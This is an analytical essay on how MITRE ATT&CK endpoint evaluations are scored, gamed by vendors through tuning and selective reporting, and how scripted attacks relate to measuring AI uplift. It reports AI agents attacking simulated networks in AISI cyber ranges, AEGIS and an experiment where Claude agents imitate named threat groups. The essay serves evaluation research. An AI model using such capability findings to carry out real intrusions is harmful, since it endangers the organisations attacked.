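Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, a review of the 2022 results, argues that the evaluations are valuable because of this policy, since security teams want different things. One technique in that round was File and Directory Discovery, or looking through folders. As with ipconfig, one team may want an alert each time and another only a record. The product that looks like the winner because it names the technique for every substep may also be the noisiest. Ranking the products would mean choosing one team's preference over the other's.

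A ranking would also suggest more precision than the test has. In 2022, SentinelOne had analytic detections for 108 substeps and Palo Alto Networks had them for 107. A ranking by that count would put SentinelOne higher because of one action in one staged attack. A different choice of procedure for that substep could have reversed the order.

Because MITRE refuses to rank vendors, trade publications and the vendors themselves do it. MITRE's website lets visitors compare three vendors at a time, so in 2023 Palo Alto Networks built a tool that compares all of them. Its published example chart plotted technique-level detections, on which the company had just scored 142 out of 143, against blocked substeps, on which it had scored 129 out of 129.

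*Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, from the security vendor Exabeam, compares reading the results to a Rorschach test, in which everyone sees a different picture. Exabeam blames the lack of clear guidance from MITRE. It adds that many customers accept marketing claims without checking the details, so a poor result can mean months of damage control. Forrester's position has shifted a little. Its 2022 review warned against treating the results as a ranking, while three years later it reported that many practitioners struggle to understand them "for good reason", since there is a lot of data and MITRE has not said which outcomes are better.

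MITRE is less neutral than its refusal to rank vendors suggests. Showing results from after configuration changes by default favoured vendors that had needed the changes, and dropping the telemetry category in 2024 favoured products that raise alerts over products that keep good records. Without ranking anyone, MITRE could also publish a few standard percentages, each with a fixed denominator, and put the results from before any changes first. Buyers would still have to decide whether they care more about visibility or fewer alerts. Vendors would still advertise their best number, but buyers could check it more easily.

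Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the testing company SE Labs is running attacks against products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others in a new British programme, with results due in January 2027. SE Labs promises "meaningful comparisons" and will give its evidence to the analyst firms Forrester and Gartner, which will add their own interpretation. This takes the interpretation away from the companies being compared, though the two firms may well interpret the same evidence differently.

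Forrester has another objection, which would apply to any ranking of MITRE's results. MITRE copies the attacks of well-known groups from public reports, so Forrester regards detecting them as the minimum a security product should achieve. On this view, a score of 100% shows that the product can handle a known group's published methods, but it is little evidence of how the product would cope with a new group.

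Many products used to fall short of that minimum. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) gives average detection scores of 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. By 2025 the average was almost 100%. Techzine takes this as a sign that the evaluation is outdated, because a good exam should produce a range of marks. Such uniformly high scores would be a serious fault in a ranking, but they are the best outcome for a test of minimum competence. The 2025 average is also inflated, because most of the weaker participants had left by then.

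### The same choice in AI tests

People who test AI attackers also have to summarize a long list of actions in one headline result. In April 2026, the UK's AISI reported how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In ten attempts, the model completed the whole attack three times and got through 22 steps on average. A writer could use the best run to report that the model can take over the network, the full completions to report that it succeeds 30% of the time, or the average to report that it completes 69% of the attack.

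The average gives a poor idea of a typical attempt. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 steps, so its other seven must have averaged about 18. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was therefore far ahead on full completions, with three against none, but only slightly ahead on how far it got when it failed.

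Average steps are still useful when no model can finish, because the completion rate stays at zero even as models improve. But the steps may differ greatly in difficulty, as substeps do in MITRE's evaluations, and an intruder who gets through 22 of them may have stolen something valuable or nothing at all. Full completions correspond better to what an attacker wants, but ten attempts give a very rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same range in six attempts out of ten. Luck alone could produce a difference of that size between two equally capable models. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

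Whether to report the best run or the average depends on whether the attacker can try again. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance is 30%. Tests on a range without an active defender can't show which figure is closer to reality.

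As models improve, they also start to share perfect scores. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, solved AISI's newer Zero Energy range in "every completed run". They still differed in time and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The perfect scores count only completed runs, a qualifier that matters much as "before configuration changes" does in MITRE's results. Leaving out a run because the simulated network crashed is reasonable, but leaving one out because the model ran out of time or money would turn a failure into a missing result.

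## How do vendors tune their products to the test?

Besides choosing a flattering denominator to describe their results, vendors can change what MITRE measures, because they install and configure their own products, know the adversary months ahead and may make changes partway through the test. Critics accuse them of using settings that no customer would want, raising alerts on almost everything, writing detection rules for one adversary and publicising only their best numbers. The evidence for these practices varies a lot. None appears to have broken MITRE's rules, though one allegation about the 2023 round would be more serious if true.

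### Settings that no customer would use

The best evidence that vendors use unusual settings comes from MITRE. Frank Duff, who then ran the evaluations, told Vamosi (2021), in *The Hacker Mind*, that some vendors "turn sensitivity up to 11" while others submit something close to the standard product. Some also switch on a sensor that they use only some of the time. Duff admitted that this made the results "a little apples to oranges".

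Such settings caused few problems on MITRE's test network, where nobody was doing ordinary work. Duff described the network as a few Windows machines and a Linux machine, and said that it was not supposed to be realistic. In a company with thousands of computers, recording every file that anyone opens takes up storage and can slow people's work.

Other evidence is weaker. Chelmo (2026), a marketing director at the security company Exabeam, writes that vendors prepare a "MITRE Mode" of their product, and that many have been accused of running configurations too heavy for a real business. He doesn't name the vendors or their accusers. Forrester lists unrealistic settings among the things a vendor claiming 100% is probably doing, but this is an informed guess. As remedies, Chelmo suggests that MITRE measure how much each product slows a computer down and test a copy bought from a reseller.

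In 2015 three antivirus testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, jointly announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them software with Bitdefender's detection engine switched on, although that engine was off by default in the version Qihoo distributed in its main markets. Buying a copy would have prevented the problem. The laboratories revoked the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year, which they could do because they were certifying the product as its users received it. MITRE lets vendors configure their own products and awards no certificate, so a vendor that did something similar in an ATT&CK Evaluation would break no obvious rule and would risk only its reputation.

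### Alerting on almost everything

Over-alerting carried no penalty in the early rounds, and Shen and colleagues couldn't compare false alarms between products because MITRE had published no data on them. The 2024 round included background noise, false-positive checks and alert counts, which made over-alerting visible. MITRE Engenuity had warned vendors well ahead by announcing the background noise and new efficiency measures in its call for participation.

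Some products were still very noisy. In a later analysis of the 2024 results, Forrester found that one vendor's product had generated over a million alerts in three scenarios. One vendor had more than 5,000 alerts marked high or critical, while others had fewer than 10. A few products showed the whole attack with fewer than 10 alerts in total per attack, so full visibility didn't require overwhelming the customer with alerts.

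Forrester also estimated what the alerts would cost. If LockBit ransomware hit 10,000 computers, sending the alerts to a central monitoring system would cost $0.006 with the products that produced the fewest alerts and $471 with those that produced the most. Under Forrester's assumptions (one kilobyte per alert and 30 cents per gigabyte), that works out to two alerts per computer and about 157,000 per computer, respectively. Analysts' time is clearly a bigger problem than storage, since an analyst who spent ten seconds on each alert would need about 11 working weeks to get through the 157,000 from a single computer.

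The new measures exposed over-alerting but did not stop it. Techzine says that in 2024 some vendors chose settings to suit MITRE's criteria and turned background noise into alerts. This makes sense if a vendor cares mostly about its detection percentage, because MITRE published the alert count beside that percentage but did not lower the percentage for extra alerts. The vendor could advertise the percentage and leave buyers to find the count. Vendors with low alert counts advertised those instead, and Cynet complained about unofficial measures such as "Best Signal-to-Noise Ratio!".

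For 2025, MITRE rebalanced the detection test towards accurate alerts that give a security team enough context to act. The number of detections still varied widely between products. According to Forrester, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Many of those hundreds had medium or low severity, so a customer might never see them. The counts were all far below a million, but they don't show that the noisiest vendor had improved its product, because the attacks were different and that vendor, which Forrester didn't name, may not have taken part.

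Some products group related alerts into one case, which Forrester thinks explains most of the low alert counts. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a product can distinguish an attack from ordinary work. MITRE's false-positive test is a better measure of that. Cybereason did well on the alert count but blocked harmless activity in that test, as did Cynet and Sophos. A buyer who looked only at the count would have missed Cybereason's mistake, which could be worse than an unnecessary alert because blocking a legitimate program stops someone from working.

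### Rules written for one adversary

MITRE expects vendors to prepare for the test. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine that the test gives vendors an opportunity to upgrade their products beforehand (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). Chelmo says engineering teams spend months preparing. Shen and colleagues object that an emulation can't show how a product would perform against a real threat when the defenders know the attack in advance.

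How much this matters depends on the detection rules the vendor writes. Suppose the adversary is known for stealing passwords saved in web browsers. A rule that flags any unfamiliar program reading those passwords would also protect customers from many other attackers. The vendor would earn the same label in the results with a rule that recognises the exact file MITRE's testers use, even though that rule would protect almost nobody.

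The evidence is clearest for changes that vendors make after initially missing an attack step, because MITRE labels those changes. CyCraft, a participant, reports that 24 of the 29 vendors in the Carbanak and FIN7 round had configuration changes and delayed detections. Shen and colleagues' quality measure is the share of a vendor's visible substeps that had neither. OpenText and Deep Instinct scored about 60%, while SentinelOne, ReaQta and CyCraft were close to 100%.

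A high quality score doesn't prove that a vendor avoided tuning, because the configuration-change label covers only changes made during the test. If a vendor writes a rule the week before, the detection looks like any other. In *Initial Thoughts From Round 2 Of MITRE's Enterprise ATT&CK Evaluation*, a Forrester analyst assumed that every product arrived already tuned and said "You can't get around that".

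Chelmo makes a more serious accusation, that many vendors added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to their threat intelligence modules during the 2023 Turla evaluation. These modules list details of known malicious files and addresses, so a product could have recognised MITRE's tool without being any better at detecting Turla. Chelmo gives no source and names no vendor, and no first-hand account from MITRE or a participant appears to support him. Exabeam sells products that work alongside those of the accused vendors, so he may have heard this from people who were there, but it remains an allegation. The timing also matters, because MITRE publishes its emulation materials after a round, and a vendor that added them then would have done nothing wrong.

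### Publicising the best numbers

Selective reporting is the easiest practice to document because vendors do it in public. Sophos announced "100% detection" in the 2025 round, with a footnote explaining that the figure came from the "Configuration Change" run. The announcement also says that 86 of the 90 actions received technique-level detections, which it describes as the highest possible scores. The headline omits that the same product raised hundreds of alerts and blocked harmless activity.

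Palo Alto Networks wrote in 2025 that its product had achieved 100% technique-level detections in the past two evaluations without delays or configuration changes. Its 2023 result was 142 out of 143, or 99.3%. The rounding hardly matters to a customer, but it is odd in a claim of a perfect score.

ESET complains in *Know your enemy* (2021) that a few participants published "boastful marketing materials" despite MITRE's guidance that nobody wins. MITRE does not appear to have penalised any of them.

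### In defence of tuning

Duff didn't blame vendors for saying that they had done well. He told Vamosi that MITRE works with vendors during the test to help them improve, and that each product has its own strengths. A vendor that studies Carbanak for six months and then ships better detection rules has done what MITRE hoped for, and its customers are safer, even if it did the work for marketing reasons.

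This is a good defence of changes that reach customers, but not of settings that a vendor switches off when the testers leave. Buyers can't tell from MITRE's published labels which changes became part of the product. Even if tuning improves a product, that doesn't make the tuned result a good estimate of how the product would handle an unannounced attacker.

MITRE also labels configuration changes, so readers can discount the detections that depended on them. Forrester's analyst counted these detections as misses when he scored the second round, but kept a separate tally for specialists who investigate break-ins and may want to know everything a product could record. Palo Alto Networks takes a similar view and points out that security teams "can't try again on the same attack step".

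MITRE had used a label against another kind of tuning. In the first round, some vendors brought in teams of human threat hunters, which made their software look better than it was. MITRE then created a separate category for detections made by a vendor's managed security service, the staff who monitor customers' networks for a fee. The label made the practice visible but also gave vendors a new category in which to show off, and in the second round some had their staff detect as much as possible. The Forrester analyst found this silly, since searching a small, clean network for an attack is more like taking a certification exam than doing the staff's real job. He told buyers to ignore these detections.

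MITRE may be moving beyond labels. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertises a 2026 evaluation with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". MITRE did not explain there what "no vendor-controlled results" means, but it might mean that results from retests will no longer be included. That would make the scores more realistic but the exercise less useful to vendors that want to learn from their mistakes.

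### Why vendors left

Participation in the enterprise evaluation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, by Poireault's count. For 2023, Techzine counts 29, and AMTSO, an industry body for security-product testing, lists 31 in *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023). Only nine of those 31 took part in 2025, alongside two newcomers, Acronis and Cyberani. Mergers explain a little of the decline, since Symantec and Carbon Black, which AMTSO lists separately, now both belong to Broadcom.

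Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed their withdrawals on 12 September. All three gave similar reasons. Microsoft said it wanted to focus on its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme, and on new products. SentinelOne wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks spoke of accelerating innovations. Infosecurity Magazine found Microsoft's decision especially surprising because the company had used its MITRE results to promote its product as recently as December 2024.

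Clancy said he was in close contact with the three companies and believed he knew their reasons. He agreed that the evaluations take a lot of staff time and conceded that MITRE, which tries to make each round harder than the last, may have gone too far in 2025. MITRE had also stopped holding an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at ManageEngine, which hoped to enter in 2026, said that vendors find it hard to tune their products for alert counts and that the cloud was "untested territory".

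Clancy worried that the test had become too hard, while Techzine thought an average near 100% made it look too easy. Both could be right, because preparing for the test may have been so expensive that the vendors willing to pay were mostly those that expected to do well.

Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, gave a harsher explanation on LinkedIn. He wrote that the evaluations had been a great initiative but had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on "PR wins, not real security improvements". He suspected that some saw MITRE's budget problems as an opportunity to step back. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, also called the exercise a giant distraction from building better products. CrowdStrike stayed in the 2025 round and advertised 100% detection, so Gofman was not defending a decision by his employer to leave.

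Clancy's explanation for the loss of 19 participants in two rounds is more convincing than MITRE's less alarming public account. In that account, Trifiletti attributes changes in participation to the programme's "natural tempo" and to how vendors balance their products and the market. Those factors could explain a drop from 30 to 27, but they don't adequately explain a loss of 19.

### Who is missing from the results

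MITRE publishes every participant's results, so a vendor that expects a bad score can keep it from being published only by not entering. The results therefore cover only the vendors that chose to enter, and the average can change when different vendors take part, even if the products stay the same.

Techzine reports that about two thirds of the participants in 2024 detected less than half of the attack. In a hypothetical round, 6 vendors each detect 95% of the attack and 13 each detect 40%, for an average of 57%. If the 13 drop out the following year and no product changes, the average rises to 95%, and the industry appears to have improved at detecting attacks. AI developers can create the same bias if they choose which evaluations their models take.

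Strong vendors also have a reason to leave, because repeating a perfect score earns them little attention and a single miss gives competitors something to use against them. Palo Alto Networks left after two rounds that it considered perfect, and in its withdrawal statement it pointed customers to tests by SE Labs and AV-Comparatives in which it had also done well. This doesn't prove that the company was avoiding risk, but a buyer who relies on the tests a vendor recommends will mostly see the ones it did well in.

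For the same reason, a vendor's absence from a round is weak evidence of its product's quality. CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 round. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Reddit user who claimed to work at CrowdStrike and suggested that the evaluation was due shortly after the global outage of July 2024, which involved the company's software. CrowdStrike might well have had more urgent work at the time.

### A rival test

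PIVOT, SE Labs' new British programme, makes some kinds of tuning harder. SE Labs does not disclose which threat groups it is imitating until testing is over, according to its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. Vendors can still guess, because SE Labs imitates known groups, including those behind the most disruptive breaches of recent years. But a vendor preparing for a dozen possible groups will probably improve its product more broadly than one preparing for two named groups.

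SE Labs' hackers began attacking the products in July 2026 and were due to finish in October. They follow each attack from the first break-in to possible theft or destruction of data. Poireault reports that the results should distinguish a product that stopped the attacker before serious harm was possible from one that detected the attacker but let them move further into the network. A count of detections could give both products the same score.

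Vendors may find it harder to report results selectively because Gartner and Forrester will see the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027. SE Labs also shows vendors their results before publication so they can fix weaknesses, which keeps some of the cooperative purpose of MITRE's tests.

PIVOT doesn't solve the problem of voluntary entry. SE Labs ran a private pilot with vendors that included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. It has promised to publish every vendor's full results from the main test, but vendors in the pilot had a chance to see how they performed before deciding whether to enter. SE Labs names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos as participants in the main test. Cisco and Trend Micro are not among them, though the list may be incomplete and they may have stayed out for unrelated reasons.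 If SE Labs also published the pilot's results, or at least listed every vendor that tried the test and then declined to enter, buyers could judge how much the final table leaves out.

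## What can a scripted attack measure, and what does it leave out?

MITRE's evaluations test different defences against the same attacker. To measure uplift, AI evaluators need to keep the defence the same and vary the help that the attacker gets. MITRE's results would therefore not answer their question even if every vendor took part and none tuned its product.

A script suits a vendor test because it keeps the attacker's behavior constant, but an uplift test needs that behavior to vary. If attackers with AI and attackers without it have to enter the same commands in the same order, they will get the same results, and the measured uplift will be zero however good the model is.

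Evaluators can loosen the script, for example by giving attackers a list of steps and letting them work out the commands. The test then measures how much AI helps someone carry out a known plan. This is useful to know, particularly for novices, who may have read a public report of an attack without knowing how to reproduce it. But the attacker doesn't have to choose an approach, because the plan already specifies one. If the testers also fix whatever breaks, the attacker never has to adapt or recover either, and AI may help most with these parts of an attack.

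### The work that goes into a script

Writing a script takes far more skill than running one. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day cyber defence exercise by Singapore's armed forces. Experts spent up to 30 person-months writing two attack paths for it, because they had to find weaknesses that could be exploited and chain them into a believable intrusion.

Before building their own system, Tung and colleagues tested two existing AI agents, Cochise and OpenHands, on the exercise's 46-machine office network without giving them a script. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and each had three attempts. Both mapped the network and listed possible weaknesses. Cochise never broke in, while OpenHands broke in every time but never reached a second machine.

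The agents kept track of what they had found but made poor decisions about how to use it. Cochise ruled out one attack because a version number didn't match, when an expert would usually have tried it anyway. OpenHands lost its connection eight times, and each time it broke in again the same way without making the connection more stable. A script would have made these decisions for them, so both agents might have looked much more capable in a scripted test.

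The evidence is limited because technical problems with the network cut every run short, and Tung and colleagues relied on their own judgement of what an expert would have done. Newer models have completed whole cyber ranges, so these particular weaknesses have probably shrunk. That changes the direction of the error in a scripted test but doesn't remove it. The test's scores are too high for a model that executes well but plans badly, and too low for one that plans well.

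Tung and colleagues' system, AEGIS, used AI to write the attack paths, which cut the work from months to days. Trainees found its scenarios about as believable and challenging as the human-written ones. A test that starts from a finished script could not detect this large gain from AI. However, AEGIS had full access to every machine while it planned, so the result doesn't measure what criminals would gain.

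### One procedure is not a technique

A script also fixes how the attacker carries out each technique. MITRE's results show how much can depend on that choice.

Archive Collected Data is the ATT&CK technique of packing up stolen files before sending them out. Shen and colleagues found that every product saw it in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, but only one product in 30 saw it in the next round. Average visibility across all techniques was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general. Shen and colleagues concluded that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring detection, because detecting two procedures for the same technique can require completely different abilities.

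The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* ranks detection rules by how hard they are to evade. Rules at the bottom look for a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, so the rule no longer works. Rules at the top look for something the technique can hardly avoid producing, whichever tool the attacker uses. A test that runs one procedure once can't distinguish a rule at the bottom from one at the top.

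NetSPI would like defenders to find such an unavoidable trace for every technique, but concedes that this is sometimes impossible, and that it is harder on a real network, where defenders can't see everything. It falls back on testing many procedures to build up an estimate. Keeping track of the procedures is also awkward, because one procedure can belong to several techniques. NetSPI gives the example of a single change to Windows settings that falls under two techniques and three tactics.

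This matters more for uplift than for comparing products. Suppose a product detects half of the procedures for a technique. A script that runs only one procedure will show the technique as either detected or missed, and both results are misleading. An attacker who can try three different procedures, chosen at random, has an 88% chance that at least one goes undetected. If AI makes it easier to come up with a second and third procedure, the attacker's chances improve a lot, but a script that allows only one procedure will show no improvement.

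### Steps that depend on each other

MITRE publishes each attack as a list of substeps, but the steps are connected. Shen and colleagues redrew the 2022 attack, which imitated Wizard Spider and Sandworm, as a graph. They linked two steps if the earlier one started the program that carried out the later one, or wrote a file that the later one read.

They then removed the steps that each product had missed and counted the connected pieces that remained. The attack involved six machines, so a product that had detected enough steps would be left with six pieces, or five if it didn't support Linux. Of the 30 products, 25 passed. Among those that failed, Rapid7's product was left with 13 pieces and Cylance's with 11.

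Passing was easier than it sounds, because Shen and colleagues drew the links themselves. Their analysis shows that most products had recorded enough to reconstruct the attack, but not that the products had done so.

The protection tests suggest that products have more difficulty acting on isolated steps than on steps in a continuous attack. The detection test included a continuous attack on one machine. MITRE split that attack into four separate protection tests, and 22 vendors took part.

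| Protection test | Products that blocked it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (longer connected attacks) | 21 of 22 each | 95.5% |
| 3 (isolated) | 16 of 22 | 72.7% |
| 4 (isolated) | 12 of 22 | 54.5% |
| 5 (isolated) | 15 of 22 | 68.2% |
| 6 (isolated) | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |

Test 4 had only two steps, and both copied information about the system, as administrators sometimes do. Shen and colleagues conclude that products need the surrounding chain of events before they can act with confidence.

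This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that tests 3 to 5 also used stealthier methods than the others. Test 6 was isolated too, and most products blocked it. To find out how much isolation matters, MITRE would have to run the same steps with and without isolation, with blocking switched on each time.

Recording the whole chain didn't guarantee a quick response either. In test 1, three products had recorded the connected steps but had not blocked the attack by the point where Shen and colleagues judged its purpose obvious.

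AI evaluators face a similar problem on the attacker's side. Testing a model on one technique at a time doesn't measure whether it can link techniques, for example by finding a password in one place and realising where else it might work. It also doesn't show which steps matter. In one 2022 scenario, a product that missed the downloaded malware starting to run would have lost the connection between everything before that step and everything after it. Missing the step where Word loaded a library file would have broken no connections, yet a count of detected steps gives both steps equal weight.

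### Why step counts mislead

Even if every step mattered equally, a count of steps could badly understate a change in the attacker's chances. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's range "The Last Ones" does, and the attacker must succeed at every one. If each step has the same independent probability of success p, the chance of completing the attack is p³². Raising p from 95% to 99% raises that chance from 19% to 72%.

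Now suppose that novices succeed at 95% of steps without AI and 99% with it. Evaluators who test the steps separately will report an uplift of 4 percentage points, while those who test the whole attack will report 53.

The calculation so far assumes that one failure ends the attempt. A real attacker can often try again, so the last two rows of this table show the results when the attacker can retry each failed step once.

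| Attacker | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% per step, no retries | 15 | 19% |
| 99% per step, no retries | 27 | 72% |
| 95% per step, one retry allowed | 31 | 92% |
| 95% per step, one retry allowed, but defenders shut out the attacker after 20% of first failures | 26 | 68% |

An attacker who can recover from one failure at each step, but is no better at any single step, does better than one who fails only 1% of the time and can't recover. If AI mostly helps people recover from mistakes, a test without recovery will miss most of its effect. In the last row, an active defender with a modest chance of shutting the attacker out after a mistake lowers the result by 24 points.

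Real steps are not independent. An attacker who struggles with one Windows task will probably struggle with the next, and a stolen administrator password can make several later steps easy. If failures cluster in the same attempts, more of the other attempts succeed at every step, so the completion rate is higher than these figures suggest for the same average skill.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Take an attack with 31 easy steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one hard step with a 20% chance. The attacker again completes the attack 19% of the time, but the average success rate per step is 97%. If AI raises the chance at the hard step from 20% to 75%, the completion rate rises to 73%, while the average per step rises by less than two points. Evaluators who track the average could easily dismiss so small a rise as noise.

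### Unfamiliar scripts and live attackers

Vendors know about MITRE's tests in advance, which is a separate weakness from the tests being scripted. A scripted attack can still be hard to stop if the vendor has not seen it before.

For *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) ran four scripted attacks at the University of Piraeus against many of the leading endpoint security products. Each attack began with a malicious file that a victim might open. They modified widely available tools rather than copying the documented methods of a particular group, so a vendor couldn't prepare by reading the usual reports. More than half of the 112 attempts succeeded, and most of those raised no alert.

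These figures aren't directly comparable with MITRE's, because the products, settings and attacks were different, and Karantzas and Patsakis designed their attacks to attract little attention. They also warned readers not to choose a product based on the results, since a skilled security team can get much better protection by changing a product's rules. The tests still show that a script can expose weaknesses that a heavily prepared vendor test might miss, but a scripted attack is fixed and can't respond to what the defenders do.

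The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a rare example of attackers responding to defenders. In two simultaneous exercises, reported in August 2026, its red team attacked a government organisation and a water utility, both of which had asked for the test. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the team broke into both, but with very different results.

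At the government organisation, the red team read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed the attack. The organisation's endpoint product had sent low- and medium-severity alerts, but nobody acted on them. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, had buried the real ones. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), analysts also dismissed a genuine alert as false because they couldn't work out who owned the server it came from.

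At the water utility, three employees clicked a malicious link. Security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which ended the attack. CISA then asked its contacts at the utility for access to another machine to test what would have happened if nobody had noticed. From there, CISA's team reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the defenders caught it again.

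Counting detections would have missed the main difference between the two organisations. An ATT&CK Evaluation would have credited the government organisation's product for alerts that nobody acted on. An uplift test that holds the defence constant therefore also has to hold constant the people who respond, or at least how well they respond. If attackers with AI had faced the government organisation and attackers without AI had faced the water utility, AI would have looked decisive even if it had contributed nothing.

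Live attackers are harder to compare, however. CISA said it used "similar tradecraft" against both organisations, but the red team sent its phishing emails to the government staff from an internal address, which is more convincing than an outside one. Two organisations are too few to show how much this mattered, although The Hacker News reports that CISA attributed the gap mainly to people and processes.

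MITRE rewrote its protection tests so that one blocked step would not end them. When the utility caught the red team, CISA similarly moved past the obstacle and continued. This is a sensible way to find more weaknesses, but evaluators in an uplift test would have to record the first attempt as a failure.

### What scripts are good for

Repeatability is still a large advantage. NetSPI criticises how people interpret MITRE's results, but it considers the method sound and likens the evaluations to a science experiment. Three of Karantzas and Patsakis's four attacks succeeded against the original version of SentinelOne's product, and none succeeded against a later version. An attacker who improvised would have done something different the second time, so it would be unclear whether the product had got better or the attacker had got worse. The repeated test shows that something changed, though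 SentinelOne may have fixed only the weaknesses those attacks exploited.

Scripts can also provide a baseline without AI. Criminals could automate attacks long before language models existed, so an AI agent's success on a range doesn't show that the AI was necessary. Suppose a fixed script gets through 40% of slightly varied copies of a network, and an AI agent gets through 90%. The agent's advantage over ordinary automation is 50 percentage points. Evaluators should also record how long the script took to write, because a novice couldn't quickly produce a script that took an expert months.

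Testers can use a known attack to check that the range is working, much as laboratories run a sample they know to be positive. If the logging server has crashed, every model will seem stealthy. Running a scripted attack before and after each session would reveal the fault, because the attack should trigger an alert. The same exercise at the government organisation in CISA's case could have shown that nobody was answering the alerts.

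ATT&CK also provides a common vocabulary for describing partial progress. Both agents that Tung and colleagues tested failed to take over the network, but ATT&CK's terms let evaluators add that one failed at initial access while the other got in and failed to move to another machine. Evaluators can get this benefit without a script by letting the attacker do anything and adding the labels afterwards, though they then have to interpret the logs to decide which label fits.

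### Two attempts to apply ATT&CK to AI

In 2025, Kouremetis and colleagues at MITRE tried to apply this approach to AI with OCCULT, a framework for testing language models on offensive cyber operations. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it as an alternative to all-or-nothing capture-the-flag challenges. OCCULT lets security experts build repeatable tests around realistic threat scenarios and includes three benchmarks.

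However, at least part of OCCULT tests knowledge rather than action. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes OCCULT as a multiple-choice benchmark on offensive tactics. A model that can pick the right technique from a list may still not notice when that technique becomes useful several hours into an attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind address a question closer to uplift by asking which parts of an attack AI would make easier or faster. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used records of past breaches and asked experts to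 estimate how demanding each stage was compared with the others.

Evaluators would then test whether AI makes those bottlenecks easier to overcome, compared with a human or non-AI tools. They would measure time, success rate, the expertise required and how easily the attacker could repeat the task against other targets. This addresses the problem of the 31 easy steps and one hard one by concentrating the testing on the hard step. It also provides the comparison that most tests of AI agents lack.

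The published experiment is less ambitious than the framework. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, 50 capture-the-flag challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11. The model worked alone on separate challenges, so its success rates measure autonomous capability at particular stages of an attack. Estimating how much cheaper the model makes a complete attack would require data on what attackers spend without it and a way to combine the stages.

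Rodriguez and colleagues compare their seven types of attack to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A fixed basket tends to overstate the rise in the cost of living, because people switch to whatever has become cheaper. Similarly, a fixed basket of attacks could understate the benefit of AI to attackers, because they will switch to the methods that AI helps with most. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which should help, but their updates, like those to ATT&CK, will lag because they rely on evidence of what attackers have already done.

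They also suggest using the framework for adversary emulation. A red team would combine what investigators know about a group with evidence of where AI makes attacks easier, and then imitate how that group might behave with AI.

### AI agents told to imitate known groups

In June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a more direct form of imitation in *Synthetic APTs*. They told AI agents to behave like five known groups, using instructions based on each group's ATT&CK page, but gave them no fixed sequence of steps. All the attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6. An AI defender, running on either the same model or the much smaller alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to secure the network beforehand and then responded to the attack for several hours.

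The study included 20 runs on two simulated networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a pair of military-style targets, a healthcare provider and a government agency. The table shows how many machines the attackers took over completely.

| Group imitated | Company, Opus 4.6 defending | Company, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
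|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Sandworm | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates, so the choice of group made no difference to who won. The attacker compromised the two machines in the Sandworm row after the defender's session had ended.

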